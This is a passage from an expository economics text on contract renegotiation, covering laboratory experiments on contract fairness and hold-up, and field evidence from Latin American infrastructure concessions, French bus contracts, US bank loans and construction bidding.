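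In a third treatment, buyers who chose a flexible contract could announce what they planned to pay at each cost, but did not have to keep to it. When costs were low, the rate of poor quality under flexible contracts fell from 23 per cent to 12 per cent. Buyers chose flexible contracts 70 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent. They still earned slightly less from flexible contracts than from rigid ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

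Brandts, Charness and Ellman found a larger effect when they let both sides write whatever they liked throughout the trade. Fehr and colleagues report that this greatly reduced conflict and that flexible contracts became clearly better than rigid ones. The two experiments differ in several ways, including whether sellers competed for the contract. But people who renegotiate real contracts usually talk to each other, so experiments with silent parties may exaggerate how much resentment a flexible price causes.

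### The same bargain with and without a contract

In the usual theory, an existing contract affects renegotiation only through its default terms. Bartling and Schmidt tested this in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (2012) by comparing two bargaining situations with identical payoffs, only one of which began with a contract. They published the final version as *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015).

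The main comparison involved 92 students in Munich, who played 24 rounds. In the treatment with contracts, a seller proposed a price for delivery on Wednesday. If the buyer accepted, they both then learned which day was best for him. The product was worth 100 to him if it arrived on that day and 50 if it arrived on any other. Wednesday had a 40 per cent chance of being the right day. If it was wrong, the seller could offer to change the day for an extra charge. If the buyer refused, the seller delivered on Wednesday at the original price.

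In the other treatment, the buyer and seller signed nothing and met only after the best day was known. For each pair that had renegotiated, Bartling and Schmidt gave a new pair the same possible gains and the same payoffs if they failed to agree. Buyers and sellers who cared only about money would behave the same way in both treatments. The seller would demand nearly all of the 50 that the change was worth, and the buyer would agree.

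Sellers with a contract asked for an extra 14.9 on average, while those without one asked for 27.0. If the original price was 60 and the new day cost the seller 20, a charge of 14.9 left the seller with about 55 and the buyer with 25, while a charge of 27.0 left them with 67 and 13. Concern for an equal division could explain why sellers asked for less than 50, but not why the two groups differed, because the final payoffs on offer were the same in both.

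Buyers were more likely to reject a given charge if they had a contract. For charges of 25 or less, they rejected 10 of 171 offers with a contract and 1 of 77 without. Overall rejection rates did not differ significantly, because sellers with a contract asked for less.

Buyers had rejected 12 per cent of the original contracts, so the greediest sellers may have dropped out of the contract treatment before renegotiation began, which would bias the comparison. When Bartling and Schmidt removed the highest 12 per cent of charges from the treatment without contracts, the average was still 24.3, so their absence explains only a small part of the difference.

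The experiment does not show why the contract mattered. Sellers may have expected buyers to feel entitled to the old price, as in Hart and Moore's theory, or to treat any increase as a loss, as in Herweg and Schmidt's. Some sellers may also have felt bound by their agreement. About a fifth of sellers with a contract changed the day free of charge, nearly always when the change cost them nothing extra.

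In *Promise-keeping Norms and Renegotiation Behavior* (2017), Krupka, Leider and Jiang study this last possibility by comparing treatments with and without renegotiation. *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* (2021) examines how promises and the chance to renegotiate them affect people's shared view of how each side should behave.

In the Munich and Zurich experiments, both sides knew the seller's cost, and in Munich they also knew the best day. These results therefore provide little evidence about the insured firm or the worker with hidden effort.

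### Whether competition makes a contract seem fair

Researchers disagree about why people accept a contract's terms as a guide to what they deserve. Hart and Moore argue that competition matters because a market price gives both sides an objective measure of what each contributes.

Fehr and colleagues found support for this. In one version of their first experiment, a computer assigned each contract to a seller at a price drawn at random from the earlier auction results. Poor quality under rigid contracts rose from 6 to 16 per cent, although prices were no lower. Buyers chose rigid contracts 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when sellers had competed.

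Bartling and Schmidt added treatments in which two sellers competed to offer the original contract, and compared them with a matching group that bargained without a contract. Having a contract still reduced the extra charge, but by no more than it had without competition.

The most likely explanation is that buyers who faced a single seller in Munich could still accept or reject her price, whereas sellers in the Zurich version without competition also lost the chance to agree to the terms. Bartling and Schmidt raise this point about an earlier version of the Zurich experiment. Brandts and colleagues also found that, without competition, rigid contracts did better than flexible ones as long as the parties could not communicate. Consent may therefore matter more than competition, although no experiment described here varies the two separately.

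In the Munich results, competition for the first contract reduced the average opening price from 64.3 to 24.8, but it also raised the price sellers asked for changing the delivery day from 14.9 to 35.6. When the parties renegotiated, buyers therefore gave back about half of what competition had saved them.

A seller who foresaw this could have opened with an even lower price. Wednesday was the wrong day 60 per cent of the time, so if every buyer had agreed to pay 35.6 for a new day, she would have received about 21 on average from those charges. That is roughly her expected cost, so she could have opened at zero and broken even. But she would have lost 20 whenever Wednesday was the right day. Sellers may have avoided this risk, or they may not have looked ahead. The average opening price is consistent with either explanation, but it does show that buyers did not receive all the expected gains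 from renegotiation, despite competition.

### Experiments on hold-up

If people refuse unfair offers, hold-up should threaten investment less than the usual theory suggests. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this with 960 participants. The experiment used investments that benefit the other party, like the redesign in the earlier example, because in theory contracts are least likely to help with these.

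Hoppe and Schmitz found that option contracts significantly improved the incentive to invest, even though the parties could renegotiate. As Fehr and colleagues describe the results, buyers often did not try to force the price down, because they expected sellers to feel entitled to the option price and refuse anything less.

The redesign example shows why an expected refusal matters. Suppose the buyer has an option to buy at 25. In the usual theory, he declines it and bargains the price down to 20. This raises his gain from 5 to 10 and leaves the seller with too little reason to invest.

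Now suppose that some sellers would rather lose the sale than accept less than 25. If such a seller refuses a lower offer, she loses her profit of 10 and the buyer loses his whole gain. He does better to pay 25 if he thinks the chance of a refusal is above one half. The redesign then earns the seller 10 more than the ordinary product would, so she makes it.

Even a seller who would have given in benefits from this, as long as the buyer cannot tell that she would have. Maskin and Moore's proof still holds for people who accept any profitable offer, but only if the buyer believes he is dealing with one. Bartling and Schmidt point out that Hoppe and Schmitz set the terms of the option themselves. The experiment therefore shows that such a contract can work, but not that a buyer and seller would find suitable terms on their own.

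In a field experiment reported in *The Importance of Hold-up in Contracting*, Iyer and Schoar ordered custom-made pens from wholesalers in India and then threatened to hold them up for a lower price. According to Fehr and colleagues, many wholesalers refused to lower the price, even though they lost a valuable sale.

These were experienced traders with their own money at stake, so their refusals suggest that the laboratory results are not limited to students. But a wholesaler, unlike an anonymous student, has a practical reason to refuse, since other customers might try the same thing if they heard that he had given in. One cannot tell from a single lost sale whether he refused out of resentment or concern for his reputation. An order for pens is also small compared with a power station or a long-term supply contract, where lawyers would usually negotiate any change and a refusal could cost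 either side far more.

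## What records of real contracts show

Companies and governments often change large contracts, and economists can count the changes from records, but interpreting the counts is harder. Under the renegotiation-proofness principle, parties who foresee a change can build it into the first contract. If they still rewrite the contract later, something may have happened that they did not foresee, or they may have signed terms they always meant to replace, as in Huberman and Kahn's models. The change may also be a case of hold-up.

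### Concessions in Latin America

From the mid-1980s, Latin American governments handed many water systems, roads and railways to private operators under concessions, which give an operator the right to run a service and collect the revenue for a limited time. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, examined 942 of these contracts in 17 countries. He counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was substantial and the contract did not provide for it, which excluded scheduled price reviews.

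By 2000, the parties had renegotiated 30 per cent of the contracts. The rate was 74 per cent in water and sanitation, 55 per cent in transport, 10 per cent in energy and 1 per cent in telecommunications. The contracts were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years, but renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award. Guasch attributes the low rates in energy and telecommunications partly to competition. A government can turn to another telephone company if one threatens to leave, but a city usually has only one water company.

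Many of the contracts were still new in 2000, so these rates are probably too low. The infrastructure organisation GI Hub found that 33 per cent of the public-private partnerships in its sample had changed, but estimated that 45 per cent change by their tenth year. Slides published by the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, credit Guasch with later figures for Latin America of 68 per cent overall and 92 per cent in water.

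### Who asked, and who gained

According to Guasch, operators requested 61 per cent of the renegotiations, governments requested 26 per cent, and the two jointly requested the rest. Operators made 83 per cent of the requests under price caps, which limit what they may charge and leave them to bear any rise in costs. They made 26 per cent of the requests under rate-of-return regulation, which adjusts prices to give the operator a set return.

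Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008), in *Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America*, looked more closely at 307 water and transport concessions. In an earlier version (2002), they report that the parties renegotiated 162 of these, but that firms initiated only 53 of the renegotiations, including four in water. This is hard to reconcile with Guasch's book, in which operators made two thirds of the requests in water. The samples differ, but both come from World Bank data. Guasch and colleagues warn that it is often unclear who started a renegotiation, because a government may reopen a contract when the operator is performing badly.

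Knowing which side asked for a renegotiation is also not enough to tell which side gained from it. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) gives examples of losses for both firms and governments. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the regional government cut the tolls on a private road shortly before an election. In Mexico, the government rescued a programme of 52 private toll roads in 1997 at a cost of $7 billion to $12 billion.

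Investors who fear that the government will cut tolls without the operator's consent will ask for better terms at the start, even though such a cut is not strictly a renegotiation. In their 2002 version, Guasch and colleagues cite estimates that the risk of such government action adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the return investors require. Even if the government keeps its word, an extra 5 points would mean charging users about 20 per cent more, or selling the concession for about 35 per cent less at taxpayers' expense.

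### Which contracts the parties changed

The table shows Guasch's figures for how often the parties renegotiated contracts with different features. The figures for bidding and direct negotiation exclude telecommunications.

| Feature | Share renegotiated | Alternative | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tariff won the contract | 60% | Highest fee to the government won | 11% |
| Required investments | 70% | Performance targets | 18% |
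| Price cap | 42% | Rate-of-return regulation | 13% |
| No regulatory agency | 61% | Regulatory agency | 17% |
| Competitive bidding | 46% | Direct negotiation | 8% |

The mix of sectors explains most of the gap in the last row between contracts awarded by bidding and those negotiated directly. More than three quarters of the directly negotiated contracts were in energy, where renegotiation was rare. If each contract had had the average chance of renegotiation for its sector, the rates would have been about 51 per cent with bidding and 20 per cent without. The gap is therefore weak evidence that bidders promise too much in order to win and then ask for more. Among the water and transport concessions, Guasch and colleagues at first found no significant effect of bidding. When they allowed for the possibility that governments chose bidding for certain kinds of project, bidding was associated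 with fewer renegotiations.

The difference between awarding a contract for the lowest tariff and awarding it for the highest fee fits the theory of credible threats better. Suppose users would pay 100 a year for a service that costs 80 to run. If firms compete by lowering the tariff, the winner may charge only 81, so it loses 1 a year by leaving. If they compete by offering the government a fee, the winner pays more at the start but still charges 100. It cannot recover the fee whether it stays or leaves, so leaving loses it 20 a year. The operator with the low tariff can therefore threaten to leave more credibly if its costs rise.

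Price caps were associated with more renegotiation even after Guasch and colleagues allowed for differences in the projects. Part of this association may come from how renegotiation is defined. If an operator's costs rise under rate-of-return regulation, the contract can already provide for a higher price, so the change doesn't count as a renegotiation. Under a price cap, the same rise in costs may require new terms, which do count.

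Renegotiation was less common when a regulator was in place at the time of the award, whether firms or governments initiated it. In the 2006 article, Guasch and colleagues find that having a regulator matters most where governance is weak. In the 2002 version, however, the effect on firms' requests was no longer statistically significant in three of five tests once they allowed for how the parties chose other contract terms. They suggest that regulators may reduce renegotiation partly by choosing better terms at the start.

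Guasch and colleagues explain why parties renegotiate by assuming that governments enforce contracts imperfectly. In their model, a firm signs before it knows its costs and tries to escape the contract if they turn out to be high. More spending on enforcement is worthwhile only up to a point, so the government accepts in advance that some firms will escape.

They also find that firms were more likely to initiate renegotiation after recessions and devaluations. The parties may have been adapting to events they had not foreseen. But a recession can also make an operator's threat to leave credible, and the operator may then demand more than it needs to stay. The records are therefore more useful for identifying which contracts are likely to be renegotiated than for explaining why.

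### Bus contracts in French cities

In *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation*, Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (2013) try to measure what parties lose because they cannot commit. They study 136 contracts between French local authorities and private transport operators from 1987 to 2001. Each lasted about five or six years. From 1993, the law required a new tender when a contract ended, but cities nearly always signed again with the same operator. Gagnepain and colleagues therefore treat the renewals as renegotiations within one long relationship.

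The cities used either cost-plus or fixed-price contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, the city pays whatever the service costs, so the operator gains nothing by saving money. Under a fixed-price contract, the operator keeps what it saves. As in Laffont and Tirole's procurement model, the operator knows how expensive its network is to run, but the city does not.

Suppose that operators' costs are spread evenly between 10 and 20, and that careful management is worth 3, net of the effort involved. Under full commitment, a city minimizing its spending would offer a fixed price of 10 in each of two periods. Operators with costs below 13 would accept, and the city would pay the others' costs.

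Once an operator has chosen cost-plus, however, the city knows that the operator's cost is above 13. The city's best new offer is then a fixed price of 13, which operators with costs up to 16 would accept. An operator with a cost of 11 can foresee this. It would gain 2 in each period by taking the price of 10 at once, but 5 by waiting for the price of 13, so it waits.

If the two periods count equally, the city's best renegotiation-proof contract offers a fixed price of 10 in both periods to operators who accept it at once, and a fixed price of 11.5 in the second period to those who start on cost-plus. Operators with costs below 11.5 accept at once, and those with costs from 11.5 to 14.5 switch in the second period. The city's savings, relative to paying everyone's costs in both periods, are a quarter smaller than they would be under full commitment.

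Gagnepain and colleagues observe the same pattern in France. Of the 20 changes from one kind of contract to the other, 17 were from cost-plus to fixed-price. A fixed-price subsidy was about 41 per cent higher after a cost-plus contract than in an unbroken series of fixed-price contracts, after allowing for differences such as the size of the network. They use this pattern to estimate the cost of renegotiation in four steps:

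1. They estimate the subsidies that each city would have paid if its operator had chosen differently.
2. From the operators' choices, they work out how costs vary and how much effort is worth.
3. They assume that the city's terms are only just renegotiation-proof, and infer from this how much weight the city gives to the operator's profit.
4. They calculate what the same city would have offered under full commitment.

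The comparison covers only cities with right-wing governments. In the average network, full commitment would have raised welfare by 2.1 million euros, or about 4 per cent. Operators would have gained 8.2 million euros, but the cost to taxpayers would have risen by 8.0 million, so taxpayers in these cities benefit from the lack of commitment.

Most of the estimated welfare gain depends on how Gagnepain and colleagues value profits. They infer that these cities value a euro of the operator's profit at about 1.2 euros. If the cities valued it at one euro, the gain from commitment would be only 0.2 million euros.

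The amounts also look unreliable because the estimated rent under renegotiation is 71.3 million euros, while the city pays the operator only 27.5 million. The operator's profit can exceed the payment only if its costs can be negative. Gagnepain and colleagues assume that costs follow a bell-shaped curve, and in the version they use for these estimates, more than a third of the curve lies below zero.

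The researchers test a rival explanation for the higher subsidies, that operators gain bargaining power over time. If that were true, subsidies should keep rising through later fixed-price contracts, but they find no such trend. This supports their own explanation, but nobody observed a city that could commit fully, so their estimate of the loss still depends on the model.

### Bank loans in the United States

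Lenders and companies change their contracts even more often. Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loans to listed American companies that began between 1996 and 2005. In 75 per cent of them, the parties changed the amount, the interest rate or the repayment date before the loan was due. For loans of more than a year, the figure was over 90 per cent. On average, the first renegotiation came less than halfway through the original term.

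The average loan was for $450 million over 3.3 years, and the average renegotiation changed the amount by $193 million and the length by 2.1 years, up or down. Fewer than 18 per cent of renegotiations involved a missed payment or a breach of the loan's financial conditions, so most of these companies were not seeking relief from financial trouble.

Roberts and Sufi recorded only the first renegotiation of each loan and left out changes that happened automatically under the contract's terms. In *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, Roberts later found that the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiate it five times, or about every nine months.

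A company was more likely to get a larger loan or a lower interest rate if its assets had grown or its debts had fallen relative to them. The same was true when it could raise money more cheaply by selling shares, which made its threat to leave the lender more credible. When the economy shrank, lenders tended to reduce credit and raise rates. The terms therefore moved in favour of the party whose alternatives had improved.

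The first contract also affected this bargaining. Many loans include a pricing grid, which automatically changes the interest rate when a measure such as the borrower's cash flow changes. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 1.5 percentage points above the market rate, and its cash flow then falls. The bank would like to lend less and charge more. Without a grid, the company can refuse and keep paying $1.5 million a year above the market rate.

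If a grid doubles the margin to 3 points, the company would owe an extra $3 million. It may then agree to repay $30 million early if the bank reduces the margin to 2.25 points, which lowers the extra interest to about $1.6 million. Roberts and Sufi likewise found that when cash flow fell, companies with such a grid were more likely to accept less credit at a higher rate than in the original contract.

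By changing the default terms, the grid gives the lender bargaining power when the company weakens. This is close to Aghion and colleagues' idea that the first contract can control renegotiation. It also shows that the parties can plan for renegotiation without preventing it. But companies that accept a grid may differ in other ways from those that don't, so the grid may not cause the whole difference.

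Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders had little relation to whether the parties renegotiated, which gives less support to the idea that sharing a loan among banks prevents renegotiation. However, most of the renegotiations they studied involved companies that were not in default, so the effect could still occur in the earlier example, where the banks had to refuse more money to a bad project.

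*Long-run Performance of Debt Renegotiations* finds that companies that renegotiated had stock returns 13 per cent higher over the next three years than similar companies that did not. This is some evidence that borrowers benefit, but lenders may agree to new terms because they already know that a company's prospects are good. A gain after renegotiation also would not show that the parties were better off when they first signed, since a lender that expected to make concessions later may have charged more at the start.

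### How builders price expected changes

Gagnepain and colleagues cite work by Bajari and Tadelis on private construction in the United States, where most contracts are either fixed-price or cost-plus. Changes are more expensive to negotiate under a fixed-price contract, which is one reason to accept the weaker incentives of a cost-plus contract.

Suppose a road will cost a builder 100. There is a 40 per cent chance that the plans will have to change, and arguing about the change would cost him another 10 in delays and legal fees. If he only needs to break even, he will bid 104. The government pays the extra 4 even if the plans never change.

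Suppose instead that the argument costs nothing and the builder can use the change to demand an extra profit of 10. Competition would push his bid down to 96, because he expects to recover 4 on average. The government might later pay 106 and appear to have lost 10, although the low bid compensated it in advance. We therefore can't tell from the final payment alone whether the extra money was wasted or was a transfer that the bidders had already priced in.

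Guasch and colleagues (2006) cite work on this question by Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, who study highway paving contracts. These contracts are useful because researchers can compare opening bids with later changes to the work. If bids rise when changes are more likely, builders probably expect the changes to cost more than they will be paid for making them. Lower bids would suggest that builders expect to profit from the changes.

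### What other records would show

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need evidence of what the parties expected when they signed, such as a bidder's private forecasts. If the bidder promised low water charges but its forecasts assumed an increase in the second year, the increase was part of its plan. If its forecasts matched its bid and a currency crisis then doubled its costs, the increase was more likely a response to bad luck.

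If a bank and a borrower replace the same clause after each good year and then sign it again in their next contract, they probably never intended to carry it out. Loans are often renegotiated, but that alone does not show that the parties planned it, because the borrower's finances may keep changing.

To identify hold-up, researchers need to know what each side would get by walking away, including in cases where the other side refused to change the contract. Suppose ten operators threaten to leave, and governments give in only to the five who would lose money by staying. This fits the theory of credible threats. Whether it is also hold-up depends on what the governments had already invested. Records that list only successful demands omit the five refusals, so researchers can't compare them with the cases where governments gave in.

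Even a change that benefits both parties may hurt someone else. The ITF slides report that governments in Chile renegotiated contracts to add investment, which suggests that they had planned the projects badly and may have been avoiding limits on public spending. Such a deal could benefit both the government and the operator but leave future taxpayers to pay for it.

The effect on the first contract would be easiest to measure if a change in the law suddenly made renegotiation harder for new contracts in one region but not in another. Researchers could then compare opening prices, investment and total payments in the two regions. If opening prices rose but investment and total payments stayed the same, renegotiation had mainly affected the timing of payments. If investment rose as well, fear of hold-up had probably been discouraging it.
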